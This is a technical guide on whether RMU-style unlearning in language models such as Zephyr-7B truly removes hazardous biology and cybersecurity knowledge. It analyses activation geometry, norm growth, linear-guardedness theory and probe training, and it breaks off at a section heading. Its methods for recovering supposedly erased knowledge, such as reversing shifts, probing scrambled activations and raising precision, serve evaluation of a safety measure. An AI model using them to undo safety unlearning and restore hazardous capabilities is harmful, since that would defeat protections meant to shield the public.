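Two of RMU's random vectors have a cosine of about 0.75, an angle of about 41°. Each has a cosine of about 0.87 with the all-ones direction, an angle of about 30°. In 4,096 dimensions, almost every draw comes within 0.02 of both cosines. Scaled to length 1, each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 0.87 along the all-ones direction and an individual part of length 0.5 in a random direction. The individual parts of two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the vectors comes almost entirely from the shared parts, which contribute 0.87², or about 0.75.

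This usually doesn't undermine the argument about adding a vector. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and found that the activations had, on average, no component along the all-ones vector. If the readers also have only a small component along it, RMU's vector u is still nearly perpendicular to them. For a reader exactly perpendicular to the all-ones vector, the typical overlap is even smaller, about 0.008, because only the part of u perpendicular to the all-ones vector can overlap with it.

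The uneven sampling does matter when a developer scrambles two topics at once. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* finds separate directions for biology and cybersecurity in the scrambled Zephyr-7B. If the two target vectors are drawn independently, their cosine is 0.75, so removing one also removes 0.75², or 56%, of the other's squared length. For truly random directions, the figure would be 0.02%. A repair aimed at biology could therefore partly restore cybersecurity too, because both vectors have only positive entries. This would not show that the model stores the two kinds of knowledge together.

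The type of normalisation also matters. Before each attention or MLP layer, the model rescales a copy of the activation to a standard length. LayerNorm, the older method, first subtracts the mean of the entries from every entry, which Gupta and colleagues show is the same as removing the component along the all-ones vector. This removes three-quarters of the squared length of RMU's target vector, leaving it half as long. It would also make the target vectors for two topics nearly orthogonal. RMSNorm, which Llama models and Zephyr-7B use, skips the subtraction, so the whole target vector remains. A value of c that works on Zephyr-7B may therefore be too small for a LayerNorm model such as GPT-J or Pythia, even if the models' activations are equally long.

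### One fixed vector or a new one at every step

Near-orthogonality also helps explain why Huu-Tien and colleagues could make a model forget when they used one fixed random vector, but not when they drew a new one at every training step. Their method, RAd, trains activations toward h₀ + c·u, where h₀ is the original activation.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | Cosine with original activations |
|---|---|---|---|
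| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% | – |
| RAd, one fixed vector | 26.5% | 56.4% | 0.11 |
| RAd, new vector at every step | 53.1% | 58.2% | 0.98 |

Huu-Tien and colleagues put the failure down to updates cancelling out, but perpendicular pushes alone would not cancel. After 500 equal steps, the number of updates in their set-up, they would still leave the activation √500 ≈ 22 step lengths from where it started, compared with 500 for steps in a single direction. The rest of the explanation lies in the loss. When u has length 1 and averages to zero over many draws, the average forget loss is

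average of ‖h − h₀ − c·u‖² = ‖h − h₀‖² + c²

The second term is constant, and the first is smallest when h = h₀. So training on vectors that keep changing mostly pulls the activation back to its original value, h₀. With a fixed vector, the minimum is at h₀ + c·u instead.

The fixed vector's cosine of 0.11 does not show whether the information was destroyed. By the formula for adding a perpendicular vector, this cosine means the added vector is nine times as long as the original activation. If training had reached RAd's target exactly, subtracting c·u would restore every activation, even though the model's WMDP score is close to chance.

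The result for changing vectors does not carry over to RMU. RMU's target contains no h₀ to pull the activation back, and its vectors do not average to zero. Their average is a vector of length 0.87 along the all-ones direction, which we can call m. The average forget loss is then

average of ‖h − c·u‖² = ‖h − c·m‖² + c²/4

This is smallest when every activation equals c·m. Even with a new vector at every step, RMU would therefore push all forget-set activations toward one point, at 87% of the intended length. The same reasoning suggests that Huu-Tien and colleagues centred their vectors on zero in the RAd test. If the entries had been drawn from between 0 and 1, the changing vectors would have moved the activations far along the all-ones direction, and the cosine could hardly have stayed at 0.98.

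## Measure lengths: how activations grow from layer to layer

Activations in most language models get longer with depth, so whether RMU's target length for Zephyr-7B, c = 6.5, is long or short depends on the layer. To interpret the length of a scrambled activation, a developer needs to know the normal length at that layer.

### Normal growth

In GPT2-XL, an open model from 2019 with 48 layers, the length of activations grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 steps, they become 1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9 times as long. The weights seem to cause much of this growth. If the MLPs of layers 30 to 43 receive random vectors of equal length, their outputs still get longer from layer to layer, at the same rate as on real text.

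Normalisation may explain why training produces such weights. Each layer makes two additions to the residual stream h:

h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + MLP(Norm(h))

Only the copy that goes into attention or the MLP is normalised. The stream itself never is, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out. In RMSNorm, the version that Zephyr-7B uses,

Norm(h) = s ⊙ √d · h / ‖h‖

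Here d is the number of entries, s holds one learned multiplier per entry, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Dividing by ‖h‖ removes all information about the length of h. To cancel an old vector in the stream, a layer would have to write its exact negative, but the layer's normalised input does not include that vector's length. It is easier to write slightly longer new content and let normalisation shrink the old content. In GPT2-XL, if no later layer writes a feature from layer 5 again, its relative strength falls to about a fifth of its original value by layer 41.

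*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a similar explanation using a simple model. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the sum is about √L long, so the next layer must write a vector of about that length to overwrite it.

Some models don't follow the pattern. In GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, activations grow faster than exponentially, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI, they get shorter across some of the layers. These models may have learned to predict the length of the stream well enough to cancel old content.

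The growth in newer models varies widely. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) gives average lengths at the last token of a prompt:

| Model | First layer | Last layer | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 1,452.6 | 139× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 93.1 | 136× |
| Pythia-12B | 85.8 | 585.1 | 7× |
| Gemma2-2B | 89.9 | 423.9 | 5× |

Model size does not explain the differences in growth. Within the Qwen3 family, activations grow the most in the smallest model, by a factor of 192. Architecture probably matters more. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that activations can grow exponentially if a model normalises only the inputs of attention and the MLP, even when training penalises large weights. If the model also normalises their outputs, growth is at most linear. Gemma 2 normalises both, which fits its small growth factor, but Pythia does not normalise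 the outputs.

The other measurements also show no standard growth rate. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that activations grew by 33% per layer in the base version of Qwen3-8B and 8% in Gemma-2-2B, over the layers it analysed. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared models layer by layer and found that activations in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as in Llama.

In some models, the layers' outputs grow more slowly with depth than the residual stream they are added to. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio drops sharply around the middle of the model and rises again only in the last few layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found that the variance of the stream grows substantially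 with depth, while the variance of the attention and MLP outputs grows only moderately.

A value of c is therefore hard to interpret unless the model and layer are known. A target of length 6.5 would be nine times as long as a first-layer activation in Llama-3.1-8B, but 7% as long as one in Gemma2-2B.

### How a long vector drowns out the rest

Suppose scrambling adds a perpendicular vector v, four times as long as the original activation a. As in the cosine calculation, the sum is √17 ≈ 4.1 times as long as a. Normalisation divides by this length, so a reaches the next layer at 1/√17, or 24%, of its size without scrambling. The rest of the input is v, which is the same for every question.

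The next layer's weights don't adjust to this, so a neuron that used to receive a signal of 10 from the original content now receives 2.4, plus a constant from v, and may no longer fire at the right times. Attention is affected more, because it scores pairs of tokens by multiplying two normalised activations. If both tokens carry the added vector, the part of the score that compares their original contents shrinks to 0.24², or about 1/17, of its previous value. Before scrambling, a token that scored 5 points more than another received e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much attention. With the gap reduced to 5/17, it receives only 1.3 times as much. The score also gains terms that mix v with the original contents, and these can shift attention to the wrong token.

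Scrambling weakens old content in GPT2-XL about as much as normal operation does between layers 5 and 41. The normal fading takes 36 layers, and training has adapted each of them to the strength at which content normally arrives. Scrambling happens in one step, and the layers after it keep their original weights.

A newly trained probe can shift its threshold to account for v and, if it reads the normalised copy, multiply its weights by 4.1. It then recovers the original reading, up to rounding error. Dilution can therefore make a model fail on every question without removing any of the information.

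### Why c must suit the layer

The same geometry shows what happens when c is too small. An activation of length r that is perpendicular to the target direction u has a squared distance of r² + c² from the target. Training can remove the c² part by adding the same vector, c·u, to the activation at every token of the forget texts. Removing the r² part is harder because it requires cancelling a different vector at each token.

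With r = 2 and c = 6.5, adding c·u reduces the squared distance from 46 to 4, and only 29% of the original content's strength reaches the next layer. With r = 19, the squared distance falls from 403 to 361, and 95% of the strength reaches the next layer. Lengths near 19 are realistic for the middle of Zephyr-7B. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured a later version of Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B's parent model, and found that the first token's activation reached a length of 265. That is about 14 times the typical length for other tokens at the same layer, so the typical length is about 19.

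*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* found this failure in practice by applying RMU to Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31, always with c = 6.5. In layers 3 to 10, the forget-set activations were shorter than 6.5 at first and grew toward that length during training. From layer 11 on, they were already longer than 6.5, their length hardly changed, and the forget loss did not converge.

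The paper's remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the original length:

target = β · ‖h₀‖ · u

Here h₀ is again the original activation. The researchers tried values of β from 2 to 10, and their layer-by-layer results use β = 5. If training only added this vector, the original content would reach the next layer at 1/√26, or about 20%, of its former size, whichever layer the developer chose.

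| Layer | WMDP biology, RMU | WMDP biology, Adaptive RMU | MMLU, Adaptive RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 30.9% | 56.8% |
| 7 | 28.8% | 23.7% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 50.9% | 27.1% | 55.9% |
| 11 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 54.0% |
| 13 | 62.1% | 35.1% | 40.9% |
| 15 | 63.0% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| 20 | 63.2% | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| 25 | 63.7% | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| 31 | 64.0% | 64.8% | 58.0% |

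Averaged over layers 11 to 31, biology accuracy is 63.3% with RMU, almost unchanged, and 48.2% with Adaptive RMU. Scaling the target clearly helps on average, but at layers 28 and 31 even Adaptive RMU leaves biology accuracy unchanged. The three MLPs it trains may not be able to produce a vector five times as long as the accumulated output of the earlier layers, at least not in 500 updates.

Length can't explain every result in these experiments. At layer 3, RMU halved biology accuracy but only lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 43.5% to 43.0%, and Adaptive RMU did no better. In Llama-3-8B, Adaptive RMU mostly failed at layers 10 to 13, where biology accuracy stayed above 62%, but it lowered accuracy to 35.5% at layer 17.

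A longer target can also do more damage to knowledge the model is meant to keep. Using Adaptive RMU at layer 7 to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B lowered accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects from 58.9% to 39.4%.

The paper explains the need for a larger c in later layers by their lower sensitivity to noise. Let F be the layer under test, h̄ the average forget-set activation and ξ a fixed noise vector:

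noise sensitivity = ‖F(h̄ + ξ) − F(h̄)‖² / ‖F(h̄)‖²

In Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, this ratio falls with depth. The researchers take this to mean that later layers are more robust and need more noise to disrupt them. But growing activations would produce the same trend even if all layers were equally robust. Most of a layer's output is the stream it received, so the ratio is roughly ‖ξ‖²/‖h̄‖². If the noise keeps the same length while the activations double in length, the ratio falls to a quarter. Scaling the noise to the length of the activation would make the test fairer.

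Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Mixtral-8x7B, both at layer 7, and to 300 for Yi-34B at layer 15. Because c can vary this much, anyone who scrambles a new model's activations should measure them at the chosen layer before setting it.

### Greater length or changed direction?

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to greater length, because a random vector worked as well as CUT's vector of the same length. When they trained Yi-34B, activations on hazardous text became far longer after about 200 steps, while those on harmless biology and computer science text stayed close to their original length. In Zephyr-7B, a larger c lowers WMDP accuracy further.

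However, normalisation removes an activation's length before attention or an MLP uses it. If scrambling multiplied an activation by 4 without changing its direction, the next attention layer would receive the same input as without scrambling. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) states that, in language models generally, what a layer computes depends far more on the direction of the stream than on its length.

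Lengthening an activation without changing its direction would still do some harm. Later layers would add outputs of the usual length to an activation four times as long, so each output would change its direction only about a quarter as much as before. A fact that a later layer retrieves could then be too weak to affect the answer.

The evidence for the length account doesn't separate these effects, because a longer target also turns the activation further. On Zephyr-7B, the cosine between forget-set activations and u rose with c until most values were close to 1. Li and colleagues' result shows that no *particular* new direction is necessary, but not that direction doesn't matter. Huu-Tien and colleagues found much the same with RAd, which adds a vector to the original activation. On Zephyr-7B, WMDP accuracy fell to 25.6% with a random vector and to 28.2% with a vector that represents truthfulness.

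RAb, which subtracts a direction, might seem to offer a test without added length. Its target is

h₀ − c · (h₀ · w) · w

where w is the chosen direction, with length 1. Subtracting the truthfulness direction lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 54.4% to 32.9%. With c = 1, this formula removes the component along w and so shortens the activation, but with c above 2 it reverses the component and makes it longer. In a separate experiment on sentiment, subtracting a *random* direction brought accuracy down to 37.7%, close to the 35.4% for the sentiment direction. Since simply removing a random direction should change almost nothing, a large c could explain the result, in which case RAb would be adding a long vector too.

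A developer could separate the two effects by editing activations in the original model while it answers questions. One run would multiply the layer-7 activations by 4 and keep their direction. Another would add a long random vector and shrink the result to the original length. If the second run harms the answers more, the change of direction is mainly responsible. This outcome is more likely because the next attention layer would receive the wrong input. Length would then matter because adding a short vector can't turn a long activation very far.

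Neither account shows whether the original content survives. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* includes a proof that RMU makes the model's token scores random, and the scrambled Zephyr-7B did give lower top scores on WMDP questions than the original model. But the proof assumes that a scrambled activation equals c·u plus a small random error. If the remainder is actually the original activation, it is not random, and a suitable reader could recover the answer from it.

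### What to plot

1. Run the original and the scrambled model on the same texts: hazardous texts that were not in the forget set, harmless texts on related subjects, and ordinary prose.
2. Record the residual stream after every layer, before normalisation. Some software returns the final layer's activation after normalisation, which would look like a sudden drop.
3. Leave out the first token. It can't draw on any later token, so with a standard start marker its activation is the same for every prompt. It can also be enormous: in GPT-2 Medium, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. In a text of 512 tokens, a single activation of length 265 adds 137 to the average squared length, three times as much as RMU's whole target.
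4. Plot the last token of each question separately, since the model predicts the answer there. For the other tokens, plot the median.
5. For each layer, plot the lengths of the original activation h₀, the scrambled activation h and the difference h − h₀, on a logarithmic scale. Divide h and h − h₀ by the length of h₀ at the same layer and token, so that normal growth doesn't look like an effect of scrambling.
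6. Also plot the spread, which is the typical distance of forget-text activations from their own average, for both models.

If RMU edited layers 5 to 7, the two models' activations must be identical up to the output of layer 4. Any difference there points to a mistake in the set-up. At layer 7, even a modest increase in length should be noticeable, because activations at the same layer tend to have similar lengths. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found this in seven models, with less relative variation in models whose activations have more entries.

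A bump on hazardous texts alone shows that training lengthened those activations and largely spared the rest. The bump's height shows how close they came to the target length, but not whether the original content is gone. For an activation of length 2, adding a perpendicular vector of length 6.5 gives a length of 6.8, and replacing the activation with that vector gives 6.5. These two cases are hard to tell apart on a plot of lengths, but the spread of the activations around their average is unchanged in the first and zero in the second. Shkabrii and colleagues split the forget loss into two corresponding parts, one that moves the average and one that shrinks the spread. If the spread stays well above zero, the activations may still contain the answer, though the remaining differences could concern something else, such as the wording of the question.

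The content may be lost even without a bump, because a target as long as the original activation could take its place without changing the length. If a bump fades in later layers, this may only mean that normal growth has caught up with the added vector. By then, the layers in between have already computed their outputs from the scrambled input.

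## Work out what a linear reader could still recover

The length plots leave several possibilities open, and some algebra shows what each would mean for a linear probe. Suppose scrambling turns the original activation h₀ into h in one of four ways:

- Shift: h = h₀ + c·u. Every activation moves by the same vector.
- Shrinking: h = c·u + s·(h₀ − c·u), with s between 0 and 1. Every activation moves part of the way to the target, and the differences between activations shrink to a fraction s.
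- Deletion: h = h₀ − (h₀ · w)·w. Every activation loses its component along one direction w of length 1.
- Collapse: h = c·u. Every activation becomes the target.

As before, subtracting c·u undoes a shift, but a collapse can't be undone. Subtracting c·u, dividing by s and adding c·u back undoes shrinking. Nobody can undo a deletion using only h, because activations that differed only along w are now identical.

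### The linear-guardedness theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition under which linear probes fail. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer from the activation h, using the formula b + W·h, and training chooses b and W to minimize the average loss. The answer is linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no such probe achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which ignores h. Convex losses include cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes.

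According to the theorem, an answer is linearly guarded, meaning that no linear probe does better than guessing, exactly when the mean activation is the same for every answer. For example, if prompts about Suez and prompts about Panama have different mean activations, some linear probe does better than guessing.

One half of the proof groups the prompts by answer. For a convex loss, the average loss in each group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Because the probe is linear, that average score is the probe's score on the group's mean activation. If every answer has the same mean activation, this score is the same for every group, so the probe does no better than a constant score.

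The other half starts from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which gives each answer i its frequency pᵢ. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weights for answer i is

pᵢ · (μ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the mean activation for answer i and μ is the overall mean. If the two differ, the slope is not zero, and a small change in the weights lowers the loss.

All four operations have the form h = P·h₀ + b, where the matrix P and vector b are fixed. The difference between two answers' means becomes P·(μ₁ − μ₂), because b cancels. Belrose and colleagues prove that such an operation guards the answer exactly when P·(μ₁ − μ₂) is zero for every pair of answers.

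| Operation | Difference between the means | Reversible? | Best linear probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Unchanged | Yes | As accurate as before |
| Shrinking | Multiplied by s | Yes | As accurate as before |
| Deletion | Loses its component along w | No | Guesses only if all differences lie along w |
| Collapse | Zero | No | Guesses |

Adding c·u therefore never guards an answer that the original activations left readable, however large c is. Exact collapse always does.

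How much deletion removes depends on the direction chosen. A random w is nearly perpendicular to the differences between the answers' means, so deleting it leaves almost all of each difference in place. With k answers, the means can differ along up to k − 1 directions, so deleting one direction may not be enough for a four-choice question. When Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, they had to remove 17 dimensions.

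A well-chosen deletion can make only a small change to the activations. After Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than guessing, but accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Hiding the difference between two answers from a linear reader requires deleting the direction that joins their means. A trained probe's weights usually point in a different direction, because training also steers them away from noisy directions. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) deleted a probe's weight direction at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, where the probe separated memorised text from other text. The measured gap between the two kinds of text fell from 0.643 to 0.161. The remaining gap may be due to the means still differing. By layer 6, later computation had partly rebuilt the gap,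 and the model still recited the memorised text.

### Two answers on a line

Suppose the activations for Panama are centred at +1 along some direction and those for Suez at −1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 around each. Both canals are equally common. The best probe puts its threshold at 0, and its accuracy is

Φ(half the gap / noise) = Φ(1 / 0.5) = Φ(2) = 97.7%

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To make the shift as disruptive as possible, let u point along the same line.

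| Change | Centres | Noise | New probe | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Add 10u | 9 and 11 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 50% |
| Shrink twentyfold toward 10u | 9.45 and 9.55 | 0.025 | 97.7% | 50% |
| Shrink, then add fresh noise of 0.1 | 9.45 and 9.55 | 0.103 | 69% | 50% |
| Collapse onto 10u | 10 and 10 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The original probe still has its threshold at 0, so after any of these changes it outputs "Panama" every time. The scrambled model's later layers can fail in the same way because training did not adapt them to the changes.

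Shrinking alone does not lower accuracy, because it shrinks the noise along with the gap. But fresh noise does not shrink, and combined with the old noise it comes to √(0.025² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.103, about twice the remaining half-gap of 0.05. The accuracy is then Φ(0.05 / 0.103) ≈ 69%.

Even that figure applies to one direction only. If 16 directions each carried the same signal with independent noise, a probe could add them up. The signal would grow 16-fold and the noise only fourfold, for an accuracy of about 97%. With Gaussian noise of the same shape around both means, the best linear probe reaches Φ(D/2), where

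D² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. D measures the gap in units of noise, with all directions taken together, and any reversible linear change leaves it the same. In the example, D is 4 before scrambling and about 1 after shrinking and fresh noise.

### What nonlinear readers can add

Giving both classes the same mean activation stops linear probes but not other readers. Suppose the Suez activations are now centered on −1 half of the time and +1 the other half, and the Panama activations are centered on 0, all with noise of 0.25. Both means are zero, so the answer is linearly guarded. But a reader that answers "Panama" whenever the activation is within 0.5 of zero is right 96.6% of the time.

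In the same example, the linear rule "Suez if the activation is above 0.5" is right 73% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because accuracy isn't one. A probe trained on cross-entropy would ignore the activation and give each canal a probability of 50%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the share of pairs with different answers that a score puts in the right order. AUROC can exceed 50% even when the means are equal. A developer applying the theorem should therefore compare the probe's loss, and not just its accuracy, with that of the best constant guess.

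A nonlinear reader can also be a set of linear ones. If answer A sits at +1 and B at −1 in history questions, and the other way round in geography questions, the two answers have the same overall mean, but a separate linear probe for each subject can still recover the answer. Linear guardedness over a whole test set therefore doesn't guarantee it within each subject.

The uniqueness theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a reader with no limits could still recover the prompt, though not necessarily the answer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions, so the only difficulty with GPT-2 is computing the prompt efficiently.

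Guarding against all practical nonlinear readers is much harder than equalising means. Belrose and colleagues say that erasers built for one kind of nonlinear reader have not generalised well to others. They conjecture that blocking nonlinear readers in general, without damaging the rest of the activation, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

### What RMU leaves around its target

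RMU's forget loss is smallest at exact collapse, which would guard every answer against every reader of that layer. Training stops before that point, so we can write the scrambled activation for prompt x as

h = c·u + ε(x)

Any activation fits this equation, because ε(x) is whatever remains after subtracting the target. If RMU has learned a shift, ε(x) is the whole original activation. If it has learned to shrink activations, ε(x) is a small copy of the original, plus a constant. ε(x) could also be variation unrelated to the answer.

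*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* assumes in its proof that the random error ε(x) is Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, and describes this assumption as made without loss of generality. But such noise has the same mean for every answer, so linear guardedness follows immediately. The noise is also independent of the prompt, so a nonlinear reader would fail too. The assumption therefore presupposes that the scrambling destroyed the answer. A model run the same way twice on the same prompt produces the same ε(x), up to small numerical differences, so we can't treat it as random without checking.

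The paper's measurements fit either account. Over 3,260 questions, with 30 generated tokens each, the scrambled model's top scores had a narrow, roughly normal distribution. A shrunken copy would also give narrow scores, because the later layers would receive almost the same input each time. Pooling the scores also removes the link that matters here, between each score and its question. A long added vector would also produce the high cosines with u, so they don't distinguish the two accounts either. The paper averages activations over the tokens of a text, which hides differences between tokens.

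In their 2025 work on robustness, Huu-Tien and colleagues make a similar assumption about ordinary questions that happen to contain words from the forget set. Their evidence is that the resulting changes look roughly Gaussian when plotted along two principal components, but a sum of many meaningful features can also look Gaussian.

A small forget loss does limit some nonlinear readers. Shkabrii and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which compares how similar activations are with whether their next tokens match. With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC is zero exactly when the activations and the next tokens are independent. They prove that

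HSIC ≤ L² · p · average of ‖h − c·u‖²

where p is the frequency of the most common next token in the batch and L is how sharply the similarity measure responds to distance. The bound holds for every u and c, so we can choose c·u to be the mean of the activations. The right-hand side then contains only their spread. Moving the mean, as a shift does, contributes nothing to independence.

The bound depends on L, which can grow enough to offset the shrinking. Shrinking distances twentyfold reduces their squares to 1/400 of their original values. But a similarity measure that responds to distances twenty times as small has an L² 400 times as large, and with it HSIC returns to its original value. The bound therefore restricts readers with limited sensitivity to small distances, but not a reader that magnifies its input first.

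Shkabrii and colleagues derive a related bound of C·√HSIC on how much forgotten text a model can reproduce beyond guessing. C is larger when the model's predictions change over shorter distances. In experiments with their own method, PINT, which trains the final layer's activations to have a low HSIC, C never grew enough to cancel the fall in HSIC. This is reassuring about the model's existing output head, but a probe trained later can have a larger C because its predictions can change over shorter distances.

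The forget loss also weighs all variation equally, whether or not it concerns the answer. If the difference between answers makes up 1% of the variation, training could remove the other 99% and leave that difference intact. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* might seem to show this. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant components carry most of the variance in the MLP activations, and unlearning mainly changes those, leaving the minor ones largely unchanged. The main text shows this for gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the forget texts, and reports the same pattern for other unlearning losses.

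However, under the paper's own theorem, the squared change along a component is roughly proportional to that component's variance, so a minor component would change about as much as a dominant one relative to its normal spread. The result therefore does not establish that the answers survive in the minor components. Reisizadeh and colleagues provide better evidence against pure noise, since the output layers they trained still recovered answers from the activations of unlearned models.

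### How much rounding can hide

Rounding is one source of new error in a real model. Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, and bfloat16, a common format, keeps about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.1, the typical size of an entry in RMU's target for Zephyr-7B, neighbouring values are about 0.0005 apart. Rounding all 4,096 entries of c·u produces an error vector about 0.011 long, and its component along any one direction is typically about 0.00018.

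The fresh noise of 0.1 in the example is more than 500 times larger than the rounding error. If we treat rounding as random noise, the probe would still be about 97% accurate after a thousandfold shrinking and about 84% accurate after a 5,000-fold shrinking, so rounding hides an answer only if training comes very close to collapse.

A longer target makes rounding coarser, because the gap between neighbouring values doubles each time an entry doubles in size. For Mixtral-8x7B, where Li and colleagues set c to 300, the typical rounding error along one direction would be about 0.007. A real shift is therefore not exactly reversible, but an error of this size would add little to the example's noise of 0.5.

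Someone who has the model's weights can reduce even this rounding error by running the model in 32-bit format. Converting the 16-bit weights doesn't change their values, and the activations get 16 more bits of precision than in bfloat16. Rounding is a stricter limit for the model itself when it runs in 16 bits, and for someone who has only a recording of its 16-bit activations.

### A shift and RMU give the same score

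*Beyond Forgetting*, by Huu-Tien and colleagues, has the most informative comparison. With a random direction, RAd's target is a pure shift of the activation, while RAb's target is the activation minus c times its component along that direction.

| Training target | Zephyr-7B, WMDP | Zephyr-7B, MMLU | Mistral-7B, WMDP | Mistral-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
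| RMU: collapse onto c·u | 26.5% | 55.3% | 26.6% | 57.4% |
| RAd: add a random vector | 25.6% | 55.9% | 25.5% | 53.6% |
| RAb: subtract along a random direction | 50.2% | 57.7% | 51.1% | 58.7% |

A target that keeps all the information and one that keeps none both lower WMDP accuracy to chance, so a score near 25% could mean either a shift or a collapse.

The target in the RAb row is not a true deletion, although the row looks like the result for one. In the experiment with the 50.2% result, c was 50, so the target turns a component of size a into −49a, and dividing by −49 restores it. For a typical random direction, the target changes the activation by about 0.8 of its length.

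The side experiments in the same paper support this reading. If the runs with random directions used the same c as the concept runs beside them, accuracy on Zephyr-7B falls steadily as c grows:

| c in RAb | Typical change, relative to original length | WMDP, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 52.1% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 50.2% |
| 68 | 1.1 | 47.9% |
| 90 | 1.4 | 43.8% |
| 120 | 1.9 | 37.7% |

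All five targets are reversible, so the lower scores reflect a larger disturbance rather than more deletion. Belrose and colleagues tested true deletion more cleanly. They deleted random directions at the input of every layer of LLaMA 7B, as many as it would take to erase part-of-speech information, and the model's loss stayed at 0.69 bits per byte. Erasing the part-of-speech information itself raised the loss to 1.73.

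Training may also miss its target. Huu-Tien and colleagues applied their loss to the MLP's output at layer 7, averaged over the tokens of a text, so individual tokens could move differently as long as their average matched the target. The residual stream also contains the output of earlier layers, so even a constant MLP output would not make the stream constant. At layer 30, adding a random vector with c = 2,600 left WMDP accuracy at 47.9%. Perhaps training missed the target, or perhaps the few remaining layers could still use the altered activations.

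A developer can measure what training actually did by running the same forget texts through both models and computing

s = average of (h − h̄) · (h₀ − h̄₀) / average of ‖h₀ − h̄₀‖²

where h̄ and h̄₀ are the mean activations of the scrambled and the original model. A pure shift gives s = 1, shrinking gives the shrinking factor, and collapse gives 0. A value near 0 is not proof of collapse, because a copy with shuffled entries could give the same result. If the spread of h is also close to zero, the activations have nearly collapsed. If it is not, the developer has to find out whether the remaining differences depend on the answer.

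## Train probes on the scrambled activations

A developer can test directly whether scrambled activations still carry the answers by training a probe, a small model that predicts the answers from the activations. The developer runs questions through the scrambled model, records the activations, trains the probe on them, and scores it on other questions. This takes little compute because the scrambled model's own weights stay frozen. The hard part is working out how well the same probe would do on a model that never had the knowledge.

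### Setting up the probe

A probe on layers 1 to 4 of Zephyr-7B only measures the original model, since RMU leaves those layers unchanged. Every layer from 5 on is worth probing, but reporting only the best one inflates the result. On 637 four-choice questions, accuracy from guessing has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, and the best of 32 unrelated guessers would typically score 28.6%. Neighbouring layers give related scores, so the real inflation is smaller. Nested cross-validation avoids this inflation by choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another.

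Probe accuracy also depends on token position. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) instructed gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, to answer wrongly. A probe on the last token of each answer option still identified the right option 85% of the time. Averaging over the option's tokens gave 79%, and reading its first token gave 53%.

In some models, a few entries of the activation are so large that they dominate every dot product. Standardising prevents this by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training questions only. For Gemma-3, this raised Dingeto's accuracy from 38.9% to 73.5%.

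Probes also need regularisation, usually a penalty on large weights, because a probe on 4,096 entries can fit any labels for a few hundred questions. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) standardises the activations and uses a penalty coefficient of 10⁻⁴. No single value suits every model, so cross-validation within the training questions is the best way to choose the penalty.

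The same study fits its probe on rules the model kept and tests it on rules the model lost. This works only if the model represents both in the same way. The probe could fail merely because the activations have shifted, so a developer looking for surviving knowledge should train the probe on the scrambled activations.

All questions about one canal must stay on the same side of the train-test split, so that the probe can't repeat a year it has memorised. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught small models the birthplaces of invented people and kept all prompts about one person in the same fold.

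### Controls for what the probe learns from its own training

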